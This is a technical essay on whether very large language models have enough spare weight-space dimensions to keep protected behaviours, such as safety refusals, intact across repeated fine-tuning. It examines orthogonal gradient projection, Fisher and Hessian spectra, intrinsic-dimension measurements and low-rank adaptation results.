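# Do very large models have effectively unlimited free dimensions for protected updates?

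## What is a protected update, and what would make a dimension free?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a narrower body of data. Developers use it to specialize a general model, often more than once. For example, a company might start with a chat model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code. After each round, the company needs the model to refuse harmful requests as reliably as it did at the start. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study this exact sequence in *SafeAnchor*.

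Ordinary training does nothing to preserve the refusals. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, attribute the problem to the optimiser, which computes each step from the current batch of examples alone. The legal examples contain no harmful requests, so the training loss does not measure whether a step that improves answers about contracts also makes refusals less likely. When a model loses earlier abilities in this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

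One proposed defence restricts later training to changes that preserve existing behaviour. A protected update is a change to the weights whose effect later training must preserve. For example, the update that taught the model to refuse is protected. If the company decides that the model must also keep its medical knowledge, the update from its medical training becomes protected too. The hope is that a model with billions of weights can still change in so many directions that reserving a few for each protected update would barely limit later training.

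### Weights, updates and projection

A model's weights are a list of D numbers, where D is about seven billion in the smallest Llama-2 chat model. These numbers specify a point in a space of D dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map, and training moves that point. The gradient of the loss is an arrow in the same space that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The optimiser takes a small step in the opposite direction.

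A subspace is everything reachable by combining a chosen set of arrows, and its dimension is the number of independent arrows in that set. One arrow gives a line, and two independent arrows give a plane. Two arrows are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) attributes forgetting to the new task's gradient moving the weights in directions that are not orthogonal to those that earlier performance depends on. A protected subspace is a set of directions along which later updates may not change the model. Orthogonal projection removes the part of an update that lies in that subspace.

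Suppose a model has only two weights. The protected direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the new task requires the update u = (2, 1).

- The inner product of u and v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part of u along v is 2v = (1.2, 1.6).
- Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose inner product with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The update's length has shrunk from 2.24 to 1. The remainder still helps with the new task because it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with u. More generally, Farajtabar and colleagues prove that if projection leaves any of the gradient, a small enough step along the remainder lowers the new task's loss.

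If we add a second protected direction that is not parallel to v, the two together span the whole plane, so every update projects to zero and the model can learn nothing more. With D weights, k independent protected directions leave D − k free. Farajtabar and colleagues protect one direction for each stored example (or one for each example and output class, in the fuller version of their method). In an early form of the free-room argument, they say that a direction orthogonal to all of these always exists, because the number of weights is at least comparable to the number of data points. If the company stores a thousand refusals of a hundred tokens each and protects one direction per token, it uses 100,000 of seven billion directions, or 0.0014 per cent.

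### What a step costs the protected behaviour

Changing the weights affects behaviour strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others. To measure this difference, we can expand the loss on the protected behaviour around the current weights θ. For a change Δθ, the expansion has a slope term and a curvature term. If the model already performs the behaviour as well as it can, the slope is zero, so the curvature determines how much the change raises the loss. The Hessian, the D × D matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature.

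In practice researchers often put the Fisher information matrix, F, in its place. F measures how strongly a small change of weights alters the model's output distribution on given data. To compute it, one takes the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, multiplies that gradient by its own transpose, and averages over prompts and over answers drawn from the model. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give the reasons for preferring it: near a minimum it is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss, it needs only first derivatives, and it never has negative eigenvalues. The cost of a step is then

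loss of protected behaviour ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) score a behaviour by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses on a reference set of prompts. They assume that the starting model already matches the ideal distribution, though they note that a weaker assumption would suffice. Under these conditions, the formula holds for small steps, with an error that grows as the cube of the step's length.

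The eigenvectors of F are a set of mutually orthogonal directions, each with an eigenvalue λ that gives the curvature along it. An update with component c along one of them does ½λc² of harm there, and the total harm is the sum over all the directions. In the two-weight model, suppose λ is 10 along v and 0.001 along the perpendicular direction. A tenth of the update u has components 0.2 and 0.1 along these directions, so without projection it does about ½ × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2 of harm. Projection reduces the harm to 0.000005 and removes 80 per cent of the update's squared length.

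The elastic weight consolidation of Kirkpatrick and colleagues applies the same idea but penalizes changes instead of forbidding them. For each weight i, it adds a penalty of (λ/2)Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the new task's loss, where θᵢ* is the weight's old value, Fᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in F, and λ is here a constant that sets how much the old task counts. They compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for weights that matter more. Projection is like an infinitely stiff spring along the protected directions and no spring along the others.

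Both methods share the formula's limits. F describes the model only near the weights where it was measured, and a long training run may move the weights out of that region. Moving along a direction with a small eigenvalue also still has some effect, and these effects can add up when one update spans millions of such directions.

### The argument for nearly free protection

With these terms in place, the claim under test comes to five premises and a conclusion.

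1. Each protected behaviour occupies few directions.
2. Each new task needs few directions.
3. The two sets rarely collide.
4. The protected directions stay put during training.
5. The total room grows with model size.

**Therefore:** protection is nearly free at scale.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states the first premise, that the gradient for safe behaviour lies in a low-rank subspace, meaning one with few dimensions. It also describes the gradients of ordinary fine-tuning tasks as spanning a high-dimensional space, which counts against the second premise but may not refute it. A task that uses many directions when they are available may still be learnable through a few, in which case projection would only change which directions it uses.

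The premise about collisions rests on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where random vectors are nearly orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, which is roughly 0.00001 for seven billion dimensions. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) relies on the related fact that exponentially many random vectors in such a space can all be nearly orthogonal to each other. These vectors still span at most n dimensions, however, so they do not provide exponential room for updates. If a method strictly projects out a set of vectors that spans the whole space, it leaves nothing to train.

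Springer and colleagues formalise the intuition as a theorem, then argue against it. They model the fine-tuning update as a random vector of length η in n dimensions. The share of its squared length that falls inside a protected subspace of d dimensions is then about d/n. For d = 1,000 and n of seven billion, that is one part in seven million. The expected damage is η²/(2n) times the trace of F, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. They note that this result idealises fine-tuning by treating the update as random and F as fixed throughout training. Randomness is hard to believe of real fine-tuning, where every gradient comes from human language passing through the same layers that produce the refusals. The assumption that F is fixed is equivalent to the fourth premise.

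Their formula has the trace of F in the numerator and the number of weights in the denominator, so a bigger model gains from its size only if the trace, which is its total curvature, grows more slowly than its weight count.

Even if all five premises hold and each update uses only a few dimensions, the total grows as updates accumulate. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, note that orthogonal projection confines new tasks to successively smaller subspaces, and that it struggles most when the inputs of different tasks overlap. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) treats the exhaustion of capacity in such methods as a problem that others have already identified. The hopeful reply is that only small models, or methods that set aside more dimensions than they need, run out. Judging that reply requires knowing how many dimensions are free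 in total, and "free" can mean three different things here.

### Three meanings of "free"

In the simplest reading, a free dimension is **an unused coordinate among the D parameters**. This reading gives the largest numbers. PackNet, an earlier method, finds the individual weights that matter to a task and locks them with a mask, so its free dimensions are the unlocked weights. This count can be too high or too low. In the two-weight example, the protected direction (0.6, 0.8) involves both weights, so no coordinate is unused, yet the model can still move along a whole line with almost no harm to what is protected.

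**An unused direction in a layer's input space.** A neural network layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W. The gradient for W is then δxᵀ, an error vector times the input, so every training step lies in the span of the inputs the layer has received. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) therefore protect input directions in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task, they find the directions that carry most of the energy of the layer's inputs and restrict later learning to the space orthogonal to them. They call the span of the protected directions the core space and the orthogonal space the residual space.

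The protection comes from the null space. *KUDA* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from language models, uses the standard definition, in which the null space of a matrix A is the set of vectors v for which Av = 0. If every row of a change ΔW lies in the null space of the stored inputs, then ΔW x = 0 for each stored input x, and the layer's output for x stays the same. Unlike the Fisher formula, this holds for steps of any size. However, it covers only inputs in the span of the stored ones, and earlier layers must keep producing the same x, which they will if the same constraint applies to them.

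On this reading, there are far fewer free dimensions. Their number is limited by the hidden width, which is the number of coordinates in the vector that a layer receives for each token. A square matrix in a layer of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, but each protected input direction removes one free dimension from each of the 4,096 rows. Once 4,096 independent input directions are protected, no part of the matrix can change.

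A developer actually wants **a direction whose change has no effect on any behaviour that matters**. Kirkpatrick and colleagues come close to this when they describe the null space of the Fisher matrix as the weight changes that, by the matrix's estimate, leave the network's output entirely unchanged. But the estimate covers only the data used to compute it, so a Fisher matrix computed on refusal prompts carries no information about arithmetic or Portuguese. Nobody has a complete list of the behaviours that matter, and some unlisted behaviour may depend on what Saha and colleagues would class as a residual input direction.

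A free dimension should count only if it lies outside every protected subspace and is useful for learning something new. A direction that affects no output is safe to change, but the model cannot store anything new there.

### Models that never stop training

The difference between these counts would show up in a model that learns continually, but may never affect a company that fine-tunes three times. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Cursor already trains its coding model on interactions with real users. Its *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) gives the interval as "a new checkpoint every five hours", which would come to about 1,750 a year.

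A developer working at that pace might want to preserve what each checkpoint has learned. If each checkpoint takes up forty new directions, a number chosen only for illustration, a layer with an input width of 4,096 is full after 102 checkpoints, or about three weeks. Counting directions in the weight space of a seven-billion-parameter model instead gives room for 175 million checkpoints, or about 100,000 years. A developer who protects only the original refusals could continue for longer than either estimate, because the protected set need not grow with each checkpoint as long as the directions that carry the refusals don't change.

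## Does the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning show that protection is nearly free?

The premise that each new task needs few directions rests on experiments in which researchers let training move a model's weights only along a small number of random directions. If the model still learns the task, it did not need the other directions. The number needed is often tiny, but to judge whether a model will run out of room, a developer also has to know how many directions a protected task takes away from later ones.

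### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduce the method with a toy problem. A vector has 1,000 entries in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. That makes ten constraints on 1,000 numbers, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The codimension of a set is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the set, which here is 1,000 − 990 = 10. Li and colleagues call this the intrinsic dimension of the problem and write

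D = d_int + s,

where s is the dimension of the solution set.

Nobody can find the solution set of a real neural network by algebra, so they estimate its codimension by experiment:

1. Fix the starting weights θ₀.
2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, scale each column to length 1, and never change it.
3. Write the weights as θ = θ₀ + Pz, where z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero.
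4. Train only z.
5. Repeat with larger d until the network performs well enough.

If the solutions form a flat set of codimension c, a random subspace almost surely meets it when the subspace has at least c dimensions and almost surely misses it otherwise. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line almost always meets a given plane but misses a given line. In the toy problem, solutions first appear at d = 10, as expected from the algebra.

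Li and colleagues count a result as good enough when it reaches 90 per cent of a normally trained network's score, and they call the smallest d that achieves this d90. They chose 90 per cent because the smallest d needed for the full score varied widely and sometimes came close to D.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights reached the threshold with d = 750, or 0.4 per cent of its weights. They then tested 20 networks of different depths and widths. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24.1, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, and much of that may have been noise. They concluded that each extra weight adds one dimension to the solution set.

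Some problems need far more dimensions. When Li and colleagues shuffled the MNIST labels, so that the network had to memorise 50,000 arbitrary answers, d90 rose to 190,000 for a network with 959,610 weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could show only that d90 was above 500,000 for a network with 1.25 million weights.

### Fine-tuning language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to models already trained on large amounts of text, with the pre-trained model as θ₀. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, an ordinary matrix P with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes to store, so they used a structured random transform that doesn't require storing P. In their preferred version, training also adjusts one scale factor per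 layer, so changes can be concentrated in the layers that matter for the task. These factors count towards d.

They tested models on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC, about 3,700 training examples) and whether two questions do (QQP, about 363,000). For each model and task, they did 100 training runs, with d between 10 and 10,000 and a small search over learning rates.

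| Model | d90 on MRPC | d90 on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

They also trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily as pre-training went on, and it was lower for easy tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, than for a set of inference problems known to be hard.

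Across a range of existing models, d90 on MRPC fell as the number of weights rose. Training a family of models that differed only in size would have cost too much, so this comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of different pre-training methods.

### What current models need

These models classify sentences, whereas developers now fine-tune models that write long answers. More recent evidence comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), in which the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by adding to each weight matrix a product of two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, called the rank, determines how many parameters are trained. The comparison covered ranks from 1 to 512.

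On small and medium datasets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. It fell behind on datasets too large for the adapter, and did so sooner at lower ranks. Learning then became less efficient, but the loss did not level off at a fixed minimum. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, where the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

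Thinking Machines explains the difference by counting bits. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns only whether each answer was right, which is about one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has three million parameters. Supervised training, in which the model imitates given text, supplies about one bit per token. Thinking Machines cites earlier work estimating that a network can store two bits per parameter. If so, memorising 100 million tokens would take about 50 million parameters. Learning that generalises should need fewer parameters than memorisation, but nobody knows how many fewer.

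Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. LoRA cannot shrink below rank 1, so they built a smaller adapter. It recombines the two strongest singular directions of each weight matrix using a small matrix, which is a weighted sum of fixed random matrices. Training changes only the coefficients of that sum, and many layers can share them. With 13 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after reinforcement learning and 83 per cent after supervised training.

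The size of the improvement is unclear, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained score as 76 per cent in their text and 88.2 per cent in their results table. They found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. Larger Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to come within 5 per cent of their best performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with a trillion parameters might learn many tasks by changing only a handful of them.

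Neither adapter confines training to a random subspace, so these parameter counts are not d90 values. LoRA learns its own directions, and the 13-parameter method stays within directions that are already strong in the model. The counts still show that some useful changes to a current model require very few adjustable numbers. I expect the premise of low intrinsic dimension to hold for habits trained by reward and for short classification tasks, and to fail for teaching a model a large body of new facts.

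### The free-room argument at full strength

Suppose the developer of a model with D parameters protects k directions that are random with respect to the next task. The remaining D − k directions also form a random subspace. RoBERTa-Large can learn MRPC to the 90 per cent bar in a random subspace of about 207 dimensions, so the developer could in principle protect all but about 207 of its 355 million dimensions and still teach it MRPC.

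The argument can be extended to many tasks at once. If a random subspace of d dimensions contains a solution, the solution set should have a codimension of about d, meaning that it has about d fewer dimensions than the full weight space. Each further constraint then removes one more dimension, provided that the constraints are generic, meaning that they have no special alignment with each other. If every task imposes 207 constraints, the set of weights that solves t tasks together has 355 million − 207t dimensions, which reaches zero at t ≈ 1.7 million. With the QQP figure of 774 constraints per task, the limit is about 459,000 tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, dividing 7.6 billion weights by 13 constraints per task gives 586 million tasks. All of these figures are arithmetic, and no experiment has tested them.

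This reasoning has some mathematical support. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the solution set with probability one. It proves that, for a broad class of sets, the intrinsic dimension is at least the codimension, which is the number of constraints. It can be larger. In three-dimensional space, a plane and the surface of a sphere both have codimension 1, but their intrinsic dimensions are 1 and 3, because a random line or plane may miss the sphere. Such an overestimate is safe for the free-room argument, because the true number of constraints can only be lower than the measured one.

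Araya and colleagues also analyze a network with one hidden layer that must reproduce a smaller network exactly. If the small network has R neurons, the large one has M, and the input has N coordinates, the intrinsic dimension lies between R(N − 2) + M and R(N + 1) + M. With R = 10 and N = 100, growing the large network from 100 to 1,000 neurons increases the number of weights tenfold, from 10,200 to 102,000, but raises the intrinsic dimension only from about 1,100 to about 2,000. Each spare neuron adds about one constraint because its output has to be switched off, and its other weights can then take any value.

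### What the 90 per cent bar leaves out

If full fine-tuning scores 85 per cent, the threshold is 90 per cent of that, or 76.5 per cent. On a yes-or-no task where guessing scores 50 per cent, a model can reach it with about three quarters of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives. In the codimension argument, old tasks also need to meet only this standard, which is far too low for safe behaviour. If a model that refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests keeps 90 per cent of that score, it answers about eleven of them instead of one.

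Morris and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six maths tests show how much the bar can miss. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Trained parameters | Average score | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

Ninety per cent of the full score is 49.7, so 13 parameters meet the d90 threshold with only two thirds of the full improvement. On GSM8K alone, d90 would be zero, because the untrained model's 88.2 per cent in the same table already exceeds 90 per cent of the fully trained score. A stricter threshold raises the parameter count by a factor of thousands, to 100,352. Dividing 7.6 billion parameters by that number still leaves naive room for about 76,000 tasks, so the choice of threshold alone does not defeat the argument.

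The bar causes a deeper problem for the codimension step. Araya and colleagues point out that accepting near-solutions amounts to thickening the solution set. The thickened set has as many dimensions as the weight space, just as a sheet of paper with some thickness is three-dimensional, so its codimension is zero whatever d90 is. The measured d90 then depends on how large the region of acceptable weights is and how close it lies to θ₀.

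The pre-training experiment of Aghajanyan and colleagues fits this reading. As pre-training went on, d90 fell, even though the network had the same number of weights at every checkpoint and the weight values that solve a task do not depend on where fine-tuning starts. The main change was in θ₀, which pre-training had moved to a place from which good solutions were easier to reach. If this reading is right, low d90 is partly a property of the model's current position, and a long series of later updates could raise d90 again.

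### A protected subspace is not random

The toy problem of Li and colleagues shows why the word "generic" matters. For each of the ten groups, take the vector that has ones in that group's 100 entries and zeros elsewhere. An update changes a group's sum only if it has a component along that group's vector. Now suppose ten of the 1,000 directions are already protected for an earlier task.

If the ten protected directions are random, projection removes about 1 per cent of the squared length of the new task's gradient, and the problem remains exactly solvable. If they are the ten group vectors, projection removes the whole gradient. Updates can still use the other 990 directions, but they leave every sum unchanged, so protecting 1 per cent of the space makes the task impossible to learn.

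A deep network can produce the same behaviour in more ways, so a complete block of this kind is less likely. But the network's directions are not interchangeable either. Thinking Machines compared adapters on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, with adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately. An attention adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP adapter with 240 million. Both have far more parameters than any d90 in the table for BERT and RoBERTa, so the number of available coordinates cannot explain the difference.

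Methods that protect refusals also choose directions for their effect on how the model responds to requests, rather than at random. A new task may need to change how the model responds too.

### Few coordinates to learn, perhaps many to protect

A small update can rely on much of what the model has already learned. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d90 as the length of the shortest description of a task, given the pre-trained model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the mathematical knowledge was already in their model and that training may only have changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. If so, the 13 parameters contain very little of the skill. A later update could therefore damage the arithmetic they depend on without changing any of them.

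To protect the skill, a developer has to protect every direction along which a change would noticeably lower the score. In the toy problem, the number of these directions equals the intrinsic dimension, because there are ten sums to get right and ten independent ways to spoil them. In a language model, the two numbers may differ. Even if a model could learn to refuse harmful requests with a few hundred coordinates, we would still not know how many directions could make it stop refusing. The d90 experiments therefore support the claim that new tasks need few directions, but they are much weaker evidence that protected behaviours occupy few.

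Training in a small random subspace doesn't protect other behaviours either. Suppose a task requires the weights to move one unit along a particular direction. A random subspace with d of the D weight dimensions captures only about d/D of that direction's squared length, so the weights must move about √(D/d) units to make one unit of progress. When d is 207 and D is 355 million, that is about 1,300 units. Nearly all of this movement is in directions that don't help the task but may affect other behaviours.

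This cancels the benefit of high dimension in the theorem that Springer and colleagues formalise. Their formula divides the update's squared length by the number of weights, D. Here the squared length is D/d, so D cancels and the expected damage is the trace of the Fisher matrix divided by 2d. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes a single required direction and small steps. The effect is also small while most of the space is free. Even with half the dimensions protected, the update is only about 1.4 times as long. But learning the last of the 1.7 million tasks would require enormous changes to the weights.

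Developers can avoid some of this by storing updates separately. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that many tasks can share one frozen model, with a short list of numbers for each, and Thinking Machines describes servers that keep many adapters in memory at once. Training a law adapter then cannot overwrite the medical one. For separate skills, this kind of protection needs little extra storage. Refusals, however, must hold whichever adapter is active. The medical adapter changes the model and may change its refusals, so keeping an untouched copy of the original does not make the medical version safe.

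### When tasks share the same few directions

The naive room also depends on the assumption that different tasks use different directions. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, report evidence against this. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, a language model, and 50 versions of an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For each layer, they stacked the weights of all the models, subtracted the average, and found the directions that accounted for most of the remaining variation. A few directions captured most of the variation across very different tasks. If every task used its own directions, the number needed would have grown as they added models.

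Kaushik and colleagues present this mainly as an advantage, since a shared subspace would make models easier to compress and merge. But it may also make protected updates more likely to collide, because tasks that each need few directions may all need the same few. Suppose each task uses ten directions in a layer of width 4,096. If those directions are random, a second task's update has on average 0.24 per cent of its squared length inside the first task's protected subspace. If both tasks instead use random directions within the same 20-dimensional subspace, the average is 50 per cent, and protecting both will typically use up all 20 dimensions. A third task that needs directions in that subspace then has none available, although 4,076 dimensions remain free elsewhere in the layer.

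This inference has limits. Kaushik and colleagues offer their theory as motivation and say that it does not prove a universal subspace exists. The directions that vary most between models may not be the ones that most affect behaviour. The random-subspace experiments also seem to show that a task's usual directions are not the only ones that work, since models still learn in a random subspace, which has no special alignment with the shared one.

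However, a random subspace almost always retains a small component along every shared direction, and training can use that component by taking longer steps. Strict projection removes it completely, as in the toy problem with the ten group vectors. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by projecting out the shared subspace, or the directions that protect refusals, and then measuring d90 again. Li and colleagues and Aghajanyan and colleagues drew their random subspaces from the full parameter space.

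## Do concentrated Hessian spectra mean that most directions can be changed harmlessly?

The d90 experiments provide little evidence about how many directions could damage what a model already does. The eigenvalues of the Hessian measure that more directly, and researchers repeatedly find a few large eigenvalues and a vast number close to zero. If a small eigenvalue meant a harmless direction, a model with billions of weights would have billions of harmless directions.

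### Estimating a matrix that is too large to store

The spectrum of a Hessian is the list of its eigenvalues, one for each weight. At a minimum of the loss, a step of length c along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λc².

For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can write it down. Researchers can still multiply it by a vector v, because the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

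Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

The Lanczos algorithm builds a small summary of the spectrum from a series of these products:

1. Pick a random direction q₁ of length 1 and compute Hq₁.
2. Remove the part of Hq₁ that lies along q₁ and scale the remainder to length 1. This is q₂.
3. Compute Hq₂, remove the parts along q₁ and q₂, and continue in the same way for m steps.
4. Form an m × m matrix from the inner products of each q with each Hq, and find its eigenvalues by ordinary means.

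Each of the m resulting values stands for a group of eigenvalues of the full Hessian, and its weight estimates the fraction of all directions that belong to the group.

More steps give finer groups. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest one. Ten steps therefore reach about one hundredth of the largest, and 1,200 steps reach less than a millionth.

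Rounding errors are another limit because they gradually make the q vectors less perpendicular, and the algorithm then returns extra copies of the same eigenvalue, called ghosts. Subtracting each new vector's components along all earlier q vectors prevents ghosts, but requires keeping all the q vectors in memory. For a model with only 150 million weights, Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes per checkpoint.

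### What the measured spectra look like

In 2016 and 2017, Sagun and colleagues showed that the Hessian spectrum of a trained classifier splits into a bulk of small eigenvalues and a few much larger outliers. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) credit them with the original finding. The number of outliers roughly equals the number of classes, so a network that recognises ten digits has about ten. Ghorbani and colleagues, and also Papyan, later used Lanczos estimates to find the same split in larger vision networks.

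Estimates of Hessian spectra for large language models began to appear in 2025. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek, mostly with ten Lanczos steps on text from Wikipedia and news sites. Nearly all the spectral weight was in one peak close to zero. The rest had a combined weight of around 10⁻¹⁰, which would correspond to about seven directions out of 70 billion.

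Ten steps cannot show that the other directions are flat, so this result is not strong support for the free-room argument. The largest eigenvalue in the Wikipedia run was about 82,000 in size. By the rule of thumb, the estimate could not separate eigenvalues below about 800 in size from the near-zero peak. Along a direction with eigenvalue 800, a step of length 0.05 changes the loss by 1, so some directions inside that peak could be very steep. Granziol also skipped the repeated subtraction to save memory. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this produced several ghosts within 25 steps, so he recommends using fewer than 20.

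The estimate by Granziol and Juarev for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters has similar limits. They used ten steps, no repeated subtraction and sequences of only 64 tokens, and they call the resulting plot "only indicative". The estimated spectrum also depends on ε. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, clear outliers appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² they vanished and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. They used 10⁻⁴ for the 120-billion-parameter model, but the best value may differ between models.

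Both large models also had large negative eigenvalues. The loss curves downwards along these directions, which cannot happen at a minimum, so the models were not at a minimum for the text used in the measurement. For Pythia-12B, Granziol found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used more of the model's own training data, but remained on Wikipedia text. The formula for harm, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, assumes that the model already performs the protected behaviour as well as it can, so these spectra cannot simply replace F.

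Meterez and colleagues used a smaller model so that they could measure the spectrum in finer detail. They trained a 150-million-parameter language model on three billion tokens, ran 1,200 Lanczos steps with full reorthogonalization, and checked the procedure on artificial spectra with known values. They also measured the Gauss–Newton matrix, a part of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues. For the usual language-model loss, this is the Fisher matrix on the training text.

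Their spectrum has a head of large eigenvalues that ends near rank 8,192, the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. This fits the earlier results, since predicting the next token is a classification problem with one class per token. Most of the head lies in the unembedding layer, which turns the final hidden vector into a score for each token. The break at the end of the head is clear at batch sizes of 1 and 64 but not at 1,024. If the pattern carries over to an eight-billion-parameter model with 128,000 tokens, the head would hold 128,000 directions, or only 0.0016 per cent of the total.

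Beyond the head, the eigenvalues decline steadily rather than dropping to zero. They are roughly inversely proportional to their rank, as far down as the method can resolve. This estimate is the most trustworthy of the three, although the model is small and had no safety training.

### Why a random update does so little harm

The d/n share in Springer and colleagues' theorem has a short derivation. Let g be a random vector of length 1 in n dimensions, and let the protected subspace have d dimensions. Since all directions are equally likely, we can rotate the coordinate axes so that the first d span the protected subspace.

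The squares of g's n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they have the same average, so each averages 1/n. The share of g's squared length inside the subspace is the sum of the first d squares, which averages d/n. Individual draws stay close to this average when d is large. For d = 1,000, the standard deviation is about 4.5 per cent of the average.

To get the harm, turn the axes again so that they match the eigenvectors of F. An update ηg then does harm of

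½η²(λ₁g₁² + λ₂g₂² + … + λₙgₙ²),

and replacing each square by its average gives the theorem's expected damage, η²/(2n) times the sum of the eigenvalues.

If ten Hessian eigenvalues equal 100 and the rest are zero, a random update of length 1 causes average harm of 0.0005 in a model with a million weights and 0.0000005 in a model with a billion. The ten harmful directions have the same curvature in both models, but in the larger one a random update has, on average, a thousandth of the squared length along them.

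### A billion small curvatures

The result changes if the other eigenvalues are tiny instead of zero. A bulk of 10⁹ directions with eigenvalues of 10⁻⁶ has a total curvature of 1,000, the same as ten outliers with eigenvalues of 100. Removing all ten outlier directions from a random update then only halves its expected harm, because the other half comes from the bulk.

For a single short update, this hardly matters. An update of length 1 in the bulk does harm of 0.0000005, against 50 for an update of the same length along an outlier. But fine-tuning usually changes most of the weights a little, so a model with more weights tends to receive a longer update. If each weight moves by about s, the squared length η² is ns², and the expected harm becomes

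½s² × (sum of the eigenvalues).

The number of weights cancels out. With s = 0.001 and a total curvature of 2,000, the harm is 0.001, which is still small. But in a model with ten times as many weights and the same bulk eigenvalue, the bulk would contribute ten times as much harm if s stayed constant. Whether it does depends on the optimiser and the learning rate, and a smaller s in larger models would offset some of the increase.

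The exact height of the bulk is therefore crucial, but the large-model estimates do not determine it. In one run on the 70-billion-parameter model, the near-zero peak lay at 0.01. In another, it lay at around 10⁻⁶, which Granziol considers more typical and cannot confidently distinguish from zero. Multiplied by 70 billion directions, these values give total curvatures of 700 million and 70,000. With s = 0.001, the formula yields harm of 350 for the first run, far outside the range where it is valid, and 0.035 for the second.

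A simple network shows that a clear gap between outliers and bulk does not make the bulk negligible. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) study networks whose layers only multiply by matrices, trained on data with no dominant directions. They prove that with L layers, the outliers are about L times as large as the non-zero bulk eigenvalues. This gap comes from the network's depth, so perfectly even data would not remove it. For a network with twelve layers, 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a task of rank 10, their formulas give 100 outliers and 1,800 non-zero bulk eigenvalues. If each of these bulk eigenvalues is 1, each outlier is about 12. The outliers then total about 1,200 and the bulk totals 1,800, so the bulk holds about 60 per cent of the curvature.

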